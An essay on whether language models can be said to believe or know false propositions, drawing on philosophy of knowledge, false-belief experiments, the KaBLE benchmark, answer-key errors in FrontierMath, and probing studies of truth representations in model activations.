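# Ascribing False Beliefs and Knowledge to Language Models

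## What it means to ascribe a belief and to ascribe knowledge

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots run on such models, and people who test or use them often describe them as they would describe people, saying that a model knows the capital of France or thinks that a film came out in 1998. Philosophers call such a claim an ascription, because the speaker ascribes a mental state with a stated content to someone or something. People can believe something false, but nearly all philosophers hold that nobody can know it. So an evaluator (the person or system that makes the ascription) who knows that a claim is false cannot say that the model knows it, but may still be able to say that the model believes it.

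People believe and know propositions, which are true or false and can be expressed by sentences such as "2+2=4". Belief is one of several attitudes a thinker can take to a proposition, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that believing a war has broken out is very different from having that as a goal, though the proposition is the same. A thinker can also hold a belief without actively thinking about it. Chalmers, for example, still believes when asleep that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network would hold such standing beliefs in its weights, the numbers set by training, and active judgements in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1.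 Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

It takes more to know something than to believe it. On the traditional analysis, as Hannon sets it out in *'Knows' Entails Truth*, a person knows a proposition p if and only if she believes p, has sufficient justification for believing it, and p is true. Few philosophers now think these conditions are enough. Some have doubted that knowledge requires justification or even belief, but almost none have doubted that it requires truth.

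A language model acquires any beliefs or knowledge it has through training. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In pre-training, developers run the network over vast amounts of internet text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the tokens that actually came next (Keeling and Street 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). To generate text, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the process. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it may draw "David" and then "Fincher". A pre-trained model has had no training beyond pre-training, while the models behind chatbots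 have also been fine-tuned. In one common method of fine-tuning, people rate the model's outputs, developers train a second model on the ratings, and they use its scores to adjust the original model's weights (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues 2024, *Are Language Models Rational?*). Raters can reward answers for being helpful, concise or true.

### The basic argument

Suppose an evaluator asks a model M for the capital of Australia, and M answers that it is Sydney. The evaluator knows that the capital is Canberra. Let p be the proposition that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

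1. p is false, and the evaluator knows this.
2. "M knows that p" entails p. That is, the ascription cannot be true unless p is true.
3. So M does not know that p, and the evaluator can work this out.

A fact about Australia is enough to rule out the ascription, without any premise about the model. The evaluator can leave open what happens inside the network, how confident the model is, and whether it has a mind.

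An argument of the same form against "M believes that p" would need the premise that believing something entails its truth, which is plainly wrong because people can have mistaken beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues do connect belief to truth, which they describe as belief's standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes he is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not, but the false belief is still a belief even though it is defective.

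All this is consistent with the model having the belief but doesn't establish that it does. The model might have produced "Sydney" as a guess or while playing a role, and theories of belief disagree about whether it has any states that count as beliefs.

High confidence does not require truth either. Keeling and Street sort the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups. In the Sydney case, a researcher could ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, ask for the capital a hundred times and count the answers, or enter "Sydney is the capital of Australia. True or false?" and read the probability of "True". Any of these methods could give 95%, and the researcher could use them without knowing the capital of Australia. Keeling and Street doubt that such techniques reliably track credences, even if models have credences, but this doubt applies equally when the model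 answers "Canberra".

### Tests for factivity

Philosophers and linguists call a verb factive if it requires its content to be true. Step 2 is the claim that "knows" is factive. Some of the evidence comes from how people talk. Hannon observes that "I believe so, but perhaps I am wrong" sounds normal, but the same sentence with "know" sounds odd. People who claimed to know something and then find out that it is false also tend to take the claim back ("I guess I didn't really know"), though they have no reason to take back the claim that they believed it.

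Linguists also test verbs such as "know" and "believe" in negated sentences and questions, a method that Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?*, trace to Kiparsky and Kiparsky (1970). Someone who says "The model does not know that Canberra is the capital" normally takes it for granted that Canberra is the capital. So does someone who asks "Does the model know that Canberra is the capital?" If "believe" replaces "know", the assumption disappears, and the speaker could think the capital is Canberra or Sydney, or have no idea. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and say that it projects when it remains under negation or in a question.

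Degen and Tonhauser measured projection for 20 English verbs and phrases. Participants imagined overhearing a question at a party, such as "Does Edward think that Julian dances salsa?", and moved a slider to show whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa. Among 266 people, "know" had the second-highest average rating and "think" the third-lowest. When 436 people gave yes-or-no answers, "know" ranked highest. Ratings for the verbs in between changed gradually, and "inform", which is supposedly non-factive, rated at least as high as "discover", which is supposedly factive. Degen and Tonhauser conclude that projection does not pick out a distinct class of factive verbs. This raises a difficulty for linguistic theory, but it does much less to weaken the contrast between "know" and "think", which are near opposite ends of the range.

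The more serious problem is that step 2 needs an entailment, but these tests detect presuppositions. Hazlett develops this point in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*, drawing on an argument by L. Jonathan Cohen. The question "Does Melissa know that the game's started?" presupposes that the game has started but does not entail it, because questions entail nothing. So although the statement "Melissa knows that the game's started" has the same presupposition, that alone does not show that the statement entails anything about the game.

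A more direct test is to add a denial: "The model knows that Sydney is the capital, but it isn't." This sounds like a contradiction to most philosophers, but the experimental results are mixed. Degen and Tonhauser ran four entailment tasks. In two, participants judged whether the embedded claim follows from a true statement. In the other two, they judged whether sentences like "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't" are contradictory. "Know" did as well as control sentences with an undisputed entailment in only one task, a yes-or-no task about what follows. That seems to count against step 2. But in both contradiction tasks, even "be right" fell short of the controls, which included the sentence "Madison laughed loudly and she didn't laugh". If "She is right that he ate it, but he didn't" does not pass, the test is probably too strict to be strong evidence against "knows".

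The presupposition also makes the conclusion of the basic argument sound strange. "The model does not know that Sydney is the capital" seems to suggest that Sydney is the capital and that the model has missed it. Hazlett discusses a reading that avoids this suggestion. Fred asks whether Melissa knows that the game has started, and Jack, who has noticed that the television is showing last week's game, replies that she doesn't know it's started, because it hasn't. Jack means only that it is not the case that she knows it. Step 3 needs the same reading. In practice, the evaluator would do better to say that the model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital. She needs the adverb because, according to *Facts, Factives, and Contrafactives*, English, French and German have no clear example of a verb that presupposes that a belief is false, as "know" presupposes that it is true.

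### "Everyone knew the ship was unsinkable"

People sometimes say that someone knew something false. A historian might say that all the Titanic's passengers knew the ship was unsinkable, without her listeners concluding that she believes it too. The example philosophers have debated most comes from a magazine article. It begins "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" and goes on to say that two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that bacterial infection causes them. If sentences like these are literally true, step 2 is false.

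Hannon's answer relies on what Richard Holton called protagonist projection, in which a speaker describes a situation in the words the people in it would have used. One can say that a man gave a woman a diamond ring and that the diamonds turned out to be glass, without believing that diamonds can be made of glass. In the same way, the historian speaks from the passengers' point of view. Hannon suggests pressing the speaker with a follow-up question. Someone who has just said that the ancients knew the earth was flat can hardly insist that they really knew the shape of the earth.

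Buckwalter (2014), in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, ran five experiments that asked people to choose paraphrases, and concluded that the non-factive uses are not literal. For the ulcer sentence, a great majority chose "Everyone thought they knew" over "Everyone really did know".

Hazlett thinks that the ordinary word "knows" is not factive. He holds that a knowledge ascription requires that the person believes the proposition and has warrant for it, for example because a reliable process produced the belief. The speaker usually implies that the proposition is true, much as a local who mentions a gas station around the corner implies that it is open. If a detective asks how a bomb was made and a colleague replies that the FBI know it was homemade, the colleague implies that it was homemade, because the FBI's state of mind would otherwise be irrelevant. In a lecture on the history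 of medicine, what people believed is relevant in itself, so saying that they knew something does not imply that it was true. Hazlett suspects that Buckwalter's participants took themselves to be answering whether stress causes ulcers. He also notes that they split about evenly over a similar sentence with "learned", and grants that this difference still needs an explanation.

Turri (2011) objects in *Mythology of the Factive* that speakers can normally cancel an implication. "I drove home in rush hour traffic, though happily it was very light" is fine, but "They know the bomb was homemade, although it wasn't" sounds awful. Hazlett replies that an implication needs to be cancellable only in some context, and that the lecture is such a context. I find Turri's other case harder to answer.

 

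Two terrorists have arranged things so that the FBI reliably forms the false belief that their bomb was homemade, and each knows that the other knows this. One asks what the FBI has learned, and the other says, "They know the bomb was homemade." Neither terrorist could be misled about the bomb, and they are discussing the FBI's state of mind, but the reply still seems false. On Hazlett's account, the reply should be acceptable.

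The evaluator in the Sydney case doesn't need to settle this dispute. Hazlett's claim is about the word "knows", and Hannon stresses that philosophers can accept it and still hold that knowledge itself requires truth. Turri adds that people may say their ancestors knew the earth was flat, but never that their ancestors knew it was true that the earth is flat. An evaluator who agrees with Hazlett can therefore use "knows it is true that p" in step 2 and reach the same result.

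The looser usage could still cause confusion. If a model were trained only on text from before 1980, a writer might naturally say that it "knows" that stress causes ulcers, because medical opinion at the time supported the claim. Some readers would think the writer was endorsing the claim, and others would think the writer was describing the view in the old texts. Using "believes" instead avoids this confusion.

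### Ignorance and error

The model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia seems both not to know that Canberra is the capital and to believe that Sydney is. But a model can lack the knowledge without holding the false belief. Suppose an evaluator asks each of three models the question a hundred times. Model A answers "Sydney" 95 times. Model B answers "Canberra" 40 times, "Sydney" 35 times and "Melbourne" 25 times. Model C always replies that it does not know. On this evidence, none of them knows that Canberra is the capital, but only model A gives the evaluator much reason to ascribe a false belief. Model B seems undecided, and model C has no view if its replies are sincere.

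A test that counts only correct answers would score "Sydney" and "I don't know" the same, although the two replies call for different ascriptions. The difference can also affect what a system does. Software that books travel for an embassy might look up the capital if it has no belief about it, but might book flights to Sydney if it falsely believes that Sydney is the capital.

The two ascriptions also commit the evaluator to different claims. Hazlett remarks that there seems to be a sense in which ignorance, like knowledge, requires a fact, since nobody can be ignorant of something that is not true. So an evaluator who says that the model does not know that Canberra is the capital of Australia is also claiming, in the ordinary use of those words, that Canberra is the capital. If she says only that the model believes that Sydney is the capital, she is making a claim about the model and not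 about Australia. If she calls that belief false, she is also claiming that Sydney is not the capital.

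## Evaluators who know better, and evaluators who only think they do

If a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, an evaluator will probably say that the model believes this. She may have relied on the model's answer, or she may have assumed that the model agrees with her, and nobody else can tell which because the ascription is the same either way. If the model answers "Sydney", an evaluator who relies on its answer will say it believes Sydney is the capital, while one who relies on her own view will not. Psychologists use the same idea to test whether children and animals can ascribe beliefs.

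The test grew out of an argument about a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed her videotapes of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose the solution. They concluded that she had a "theory of mind", the ability to ascribe mental states such as goals to others. But according to The Open University's teaching material on the study, several philosophers independently objected that she might have been solving the problem herself, without understanding what the person wanted.

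One of these philosophers, Daniel Dennett, pointed in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978) to a kind of case that avoids the objection. In a Punch and Judy puppet show, Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff, unaware that Judy has climbed out of it while his back was turned. Young children in the audience squeal with delight. They saw Judy escape, so the box itself gives them no reason to be excited, but their reaction makes sense if they realise that Punch thinks she is still inside.

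Wimmer and Perner (1983) turned this idea into an experiment. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter asks a child where Maxi will look for it. A child who ascribes a false belief to Maxi will point to the old cupboard, but three-year-olds usually answer from their own knowledge and point to the new one. Most children get it right some time after they turn four. Some researchers have claimed that even infants understand false beliefs, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this claim is contentious and most researchers still think the ability develops in the preschool years.

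One right answer proves little, since a child could pick the old cupboard just because the story mentioned it first. Researchers therefore vary the story. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 12 stories with 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the main character sees the object move, whether the question contains the word "thinks", and which location the story mentions first and last. When the character sees the move, her belief is true and both kinds of ascriber give the same answer, so researchers check whether the answer changes when she doesn't see it. In an earlier study, people answered the false-belief questions correctly only 83% of the time.

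### Whether knowledge is easier to ascribe than belief

In *Knowledge before belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) draw on research with apes, children and adults to argue that ascribing knowledge is more basic than ascribing belief. The traditional analysis, on which knowing something involves believing it, might lead one to expect people to master belief first and knowledge later.

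Apes seem able to ascribe knowledge without being able to ascribe false beliefs. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work on chimpanzees and found solid evidence that they understand what others see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs. Researchers have since reported that apes pass some versions of the false-belief task, though not everyone accepts this. Children similarly learn to track who has had access to an event before they learn to track who is mistaken about it. Adults can do both, but in experiments by Phillips and others, they were faster to judge what someone knows than what someone believes.

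Knowledge might be easier to ascribe than false belief. To say that Maxi knows where the chocolate is, an ascriber needs only her own picture of the kitchen and a note that Maxi shares it, whereas to ascribe a false belief she needs a second picture, which she rejects. Some commentators on the paper were still not satisfied. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, accepts the difference in speed but objects that Phillips and colleagues never explain its cause. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, sees a problem with the idea that knowledge entails true belief. If everyone who knows something also truly believes it, it is hard to say why an observer should see an action as driven by one state and not the other. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, describes cases where belief seems to come first in children's development.

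Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, agree that something comes before belief ascription but doubt that it is the ascription of knowledge in the full sense. If Eve has seen Clark Kent enter a house, she knows that Superman is in the house only if she knows that Clark Kent is Superman. Whether someone knows a thing can depend on how she thinks of it, which Rakoczy and Proft call aspectuality. A young child or an ape can register that Eve saw the man go in without grasping this. Children start to handle such cases at around four, when they also start to pass false-belief tasks, and performance on the two kinds of task is strongly correlated. On this view, a basic ability to track who has witnessed what develops first, and adult ascriptions of knowledge and belief then develop together.

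The two accounts make different predictions. If Rakoczy and Proft are right, adults should lose their speed advantage when the question is whether Eve knows that *Superman* is in the house, and under time pressure they should mix up the two descriptions. Rakoczy and Proft proposed experiments to test these predictions but had no results, so their amendment is plausible but untested on this point.

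The same distinction applies to models. An evaluator might find that a fact appears thousands of times in a model's training data and conclude that the model knows it. This is like noting that Eve saw a man enter the house. A model could answer questions about Mark Twain correctly and get the same questions wrong when they use the name Samuel Clemens. An evaluator who had only checked the training data, or only tried one of the names, would miss the difference.

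### Language models as ascribers

Evaluators are often language models themselves, because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. *Believe It or Not* (2025), for example, gave a grading model descriptions of two phenomena, told it which one was false, and asked which one another model's response showed "knowledge and belief" of. Strictly, a response could show only belief in the false one, since knowledge has to be true. Like a child in a false-belief test who has watched the chocolate being moved, the grader has been told the truth and has to report what someone else thinks.

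Models vary a lot in how well they track false beliefs. Trott, Taylor and colleagues, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave a version of the false-belief task to 41 open-weight models. Only 34% were sensitive to what the character had and had not seen, and larger models were more sensitive. The task is easier when the text states the belief outright. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, studied models from three families with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". A model answers "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world.

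Models do surprisingly badly when asked about a belief the user has stated. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a set of 13,000 questions called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) to test this. They began with 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half were true statements checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half were the same statements with key details changed to make them false. They put each sentence into 13 question templates. In one, the user writes "I believe that" followed by the sentence, then asks "Do I believe that?" and offers the options yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is always yes, even when the belief is false.

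The published study covers 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), separates the models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) from GPT-4o and later models. On average, the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the older models were 38.6% less likely. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) gives scores for individual models. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones, while DeepSeek R1 acknowledged over 90% of true beliefs and 14.4% of false ones. The models often corrected the user instead of answering the question.

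The gap between true and false beliefs was much smaller when the prompt said "Mary believes that" instead of "I believe that". Accuracy was only 1.6% lower on false beliefs for the newer models, and 15.5% lower for the older ones. The newer models answered correctly on 95% of false third-person beliefs but only 62.6% of false first-person beliefs. A model that had no grasp of false belief should also fail on Mary's false beliefs, so the problem must lie in how models respond to users.

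Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 94.2% to 63.6% on false beliefs when the question became "Do I *really* believe that?" Dolan reports this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but a person might take that question as an invitation to reconsider, so I would not put much weight on this result. The models also rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood when they were given a claim to *know* something false. Instead, they tried to check the statement or rejected it without mentioning the verb. An evaluator who wants a grading model to respect the difference between "knows" and "believes" should therefore state that difference explicitly.

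These models, which Science Media Centre Spain says include Claude 3.7, Gemini 2 Flash and o3-mini, are all old by now, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, ran the first-person questions on ten open-weight models, some from 2026, but on no closed frontier models. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I believe", average accuracy across the ten models was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

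Someone who seriously doubts a true claim is making a mistake, just like someone who believes a false one, and in both cases the models tended to deny that the user had the attitude. Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that the models answer whether the claim is true when the question is whether the user believes it. For example, one user supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, reasoned that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered "No".

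To see how common this was, Nguyen and Salim had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 written chains of reasoning by strategy. In about 43% of them, the model checked the facts. On false claims, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This is only a correlation, so they also added a sentence to the prompt telling the models either to check facts or not to. The table gives average accuracy on false claims, where "positive belief" covers "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

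| Expression | No added instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive belief | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One sentence of instruction removed much of the failure, which is hard to explain if the models lacked the ability altogether. Critics of the false-belief task have similarly argued that children may fail it for reasons other than not understanding belief.

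But the improvement has a second possible explanation. The correct answer is always yes, so a model that simply became more willing to say yes would also score higher. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options and the improvement remained, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "Yes". Questions whose correct answer is no would help to settle this, and Nguyen and Salim suggest one for future work ("I believe X. Do I not believe X?"). They did run such a check on a different intervention, which reduced a model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and the model remained almost as good at saying that false claims are false. Most of the other nine models showed little or no improvement, and one became slightly worse.

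KaBLE and its follow-up test whether models acknowledge the beliefs of *users*, so they provide only indirect evidence about models that grade other models. They give some reason for optimism, because a grader reads a third party's answer and the newer models tested on KaBLE did well with third parties' beliefs. But developers often ask graders to check whether an answer is correct, and the models in Nguyen and Salim's study did worst when told to check facts. A direct test would give graders true and false answers, ask what the answering model believes, and measure whether the graders are less accurate when the answer is false.

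Nguyen and Salim checked their grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a more ordinary way, by labelling 200 chains of reasoning by hand. Their labels matched the grader's 82.5% of the time. Agreement was high on whether a response checked the facts, but clearly lower on whether it analysed the wording of the user's statement.

### When the answer key is wrong

Wimmer and Perner could not be mistaken about where the chocolate was, because they made up the story. But an evaluator who tests a model on medicine or mathematics usually relies on an answer key, which may be wrong.

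The argument that a model does not know that p starts from the premise that the evaluator knows p to be false. Suppose she only thinks p is false, and it is true. She will say that the model falsely believes p, when its belief is true and may be knowledge. She can't find the error by rechecking her reasoning, since the steps are valid and only the premise is wrong, and studying the model more closely wouldn't help either. Her claim that the model doesn't know p can be no more secure than her claim to know that p is false.

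FrontierMath shows how often even careful evaluators can be wrong. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the benchmark's original problems, which typically take a researcher in the field several hours each. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. In June it released a corrected version and reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page that 42% of the problems had contained errors. The changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of the original 350.

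Some of these errors may have been badly stated problems rather than wrong answers in the key. Such a problem might have no answer, or a different one from what its author intended. But Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a digital agency's article and so a weaker source, reports that scores rose for all models after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly the same. We would expect this if the old version had marked some correct answers as wrong. If so, an evaluator who took those marks as evidence of the models' false beliefs would have been mistaken about the answers.

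Errors in an answer key do more damage as models improve, so the better a model is, the less an evaluator should trust the key when the model's answers differ from it. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 100 wrong entries in its key, and those questions are no harder or easier than the rest. A model that gets half of all questions right will give about 450 wrong answers where the key is right and about 50 right answers where the key is wrong, so roughly one in ten of the answers marked wrong will be correct. A model that gets 90% right will give only about 90 wrong answers where the key is right, but about 90 right answers where it is wrong, so nearly half of the answers marked wrong will be correct.

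These mistakes affect ascriptions of belief much less, since an evaluator who finds out that p is true has to withdraw only the word "false". Similarly, the correct answer to KaBLE's questions about belief is yes whether or not the researchers labelled the sentence correctly, and a mislabelled sentence would only be counted in the wrong half of the results. The MASK benchmark, which tests models for lying, likewise compares what a model says with what it appears to believe and needs an answer key only to measure accuracy.

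If an evaluator corrects the answer key and finds that the model's answer was true, she still shouldn't conclude that the model knew it, because it could have guessed. She can recheck the key wherever a strong model disagrees with it, starting with the questions on which several models give the same "wrong" answer. Their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because models trained on much the same text can pick up the same mistake.

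## What makes a state with a false content a belief

A misprinted dictionary might give Sydney as the capital of Australia. A reader could pick up a false belief from it, but nobody would say that the dictionary has one. Hofweber and colleagues use dictionaries to block a quick argument that models have beliefs: models know things, knowing is a kind of believing, so models believe things. People can learn from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, because these carry information, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Similarly, when a model answers "Sydney", its output is wrong, but that alone doesn't show that it has a false belief. The further evidence an evaluator needs depends on what a belief is.

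### What the model would say and do

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous would say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste if the friend bought a pair. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, since a tactful person may keep quiet. On this view, anyone who has enough of the pattern across a wide range of situations has the belief, whatever kind of brain or machinery produces it. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which is just a matter of acting, feeling and thinking as extraverts do. His main argument is practical, that we care what people believe because we care how they will act, what they will feel and what they will infer.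 This account is closely related to interpretivism, the view that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of it ascribes.

Feelings are part of the pattern, which makes models a hard case. A person who believed that Sydney was the capital would feel some surprise on learning otherwise, and nobody knows whether a model could feel anything. Schwitzgebel thinks a system without conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer. He therefore introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, which leaves consciousness aside and requires only the right behaviour and the right transitions between states. A language model might have a belief* that p if:

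1. it would consistently output p, or something similar in content, when asked directly about p;
2. it would frequently output p when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
3. it would rarely deny p, claim ignorance about p, or deny what plainly follows from p and its other beliefs*;
4. when p and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further claim that matters to what it is about to write, it would commonly output that claim or enter a state that makes doing so easier later;
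5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against p.

Schwitzgebel intends these conditions to be imprecise and says others could be added. None of them requires the content to be true, so a state with a false content can meet them. The Sydney answer would express a false belief* if the model also said that Australia's capital is on the coast, addressed a letter for an embassy to Sydney, and kept its answer when a user merely asked whether it was sure. The model could give up the answer after reading an encyclopedia entry on Canberra and still have had the belief* until then.

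But in a model that is mostly right about Australia, a single false belief* tends to meet the third and fourth conditions less well than a true one. If the model also outputs that the federal parliament meets in Canberra and that it meets in the capital, these outputs imply that Sydney is not the capital. An evaluator who follows up on the Sydney answer may find this kind of inconsistency more often than a consistent mistake.

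Schwitzgebel found plenty of inconsistency in language models' answers in March 2025. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. "Iron" was wrong, but it did not express a false belief* because no stable disposition lay behind it. ChatGPT 4.5 likewise kept changing its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel judged that models of that time did not generally meet the conditions for belief*, though they came close enough for common knowledge such as the capital of France. That judgement may be out of date, since both models are now old.

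The account is easier to apply to a robot, because a robot can act on a state with a false content. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that left a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away, much as Maxi's mother moved the chocolate. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the old drawer, and if asked, it says that the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved them. It would be natural to say that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, and ascribing this belief explains why it went there.

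### What the model represents

Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give an account of human or mammalian belief, and would rule out other kinds of believer too early. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more practical reason to look inside a model. A researcher can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though this was truer of chatbots in 2024 than of systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, and they have no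 comparable access to a brain.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to write. Researchers search for such tags with probes. A probe is a separate program that receives some of the model's activations while the model processes a sentence, but does not receive the sentence itself. From the activations alone it has to tell whether the model takes the sentence to be true. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

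s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where x₁ to xₙ are the activations. Researchers usually set the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b by training the probe on sentences they have labelled true or false. If s is above zero, the probe outputs "true". The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, which is why researchers speak of "truth directions".

A probe can separate true sentences from false ones without detecting a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

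The first is accuracy. The tags should be mostly right on claims whose truth the researchers know and which the model ought to get right given its training, because if a model has beliefs at all, its true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well.

This condition allows for false beliefs because it applies to a whole set of claims, not to each one. Suppose a model's tags are right for 940 of 1,000 claims whose truth is settled, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is among the 60 it gets wrong. The 940 correct tags are the reason to think the tags represent truth, and because they represent truth, the other 60 are errors. If only 500 were right, no better than a coin toss, there would be no reason to think the tags represent truth, and the wrong ones would not be false beliefs.

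Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable given the model's evidence. They rejected this for most models because reasonableness is hard to test and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones. But they allow that reasonableness may be the better condition for a model trained on false text, which could draw sensible conclusions from that text and still fail the accuracy requirement.

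Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties correlate with truth in any usable set of test sentences. True, settled sentences are usually also widely believed and easy to verify online. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". They found that the probes had picked up something other than truth. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

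The second condition, coherence, addresses such failures. If the model tags "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, it should tag the negation as false and "Australia's capital is Sydney" as true. Degrees of confidence should roughly obey the laws of probability, so that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. An evaluator can test this without knowing which claims are true. She doesn't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but she knows that it is either even or odd. But a perfectly coherent set of tags could track something other than actual truth, such as what is true in a fictional world.

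Uniformity requires the same method of reading truth from a model's internal states to work across subjects. A direction that represented truth for cities and falsehood for numbers would not be uniform. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) checks for uniformity in two ways. It measures the angle between the directions that different tasks yield, and it trains a probe on one task and tests how well the probe ranks true statements above false ones on another. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear probe applied to single tokens in chains of reasoning reached only about 55% accuracy, where guessing between two equally common labels would give 50%. Probes on whole sentences passed 69%, and using separate directions for different clusters of reasoning made truth easier to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that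 a model might track truth piecemeal in this way and still have beliefs in some sense. The uniformity requirement mainly serves evaluators who want to find false beliefs in subjects where they have no labelled sentences to train on.

The last condition is use, which requires the model to rely on the tag to produce its output. Researchers test for this by altering the activations and checking how the output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined cases, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. When the researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model recommends a newspaper instead. That would be evidence of use, because making the belief less accurate made the advice worse.

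With a false belief, altering the tag should instead improve what the model does. If the model relies on its tag for "Sydney is the capital", pushing that tag towards falsity should stop the model from booking flights to Sydney for people who want to visit the parliament. The test would also help explain why a probe outputs "true" for a false sentence. Either the model has tagged the sentence wrongly or the probe has misread the tag, and the first explanation becomes much more likely if altering the tag improves what the model does.

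Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions on decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and on the outputs of single attention heads (the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones). They also used controls. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that these are needed because a probe trained on labelled data may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Researchers can detect this by comparing the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task.

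Large models did well on accuracy. Steering activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across topics. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the roles they play.

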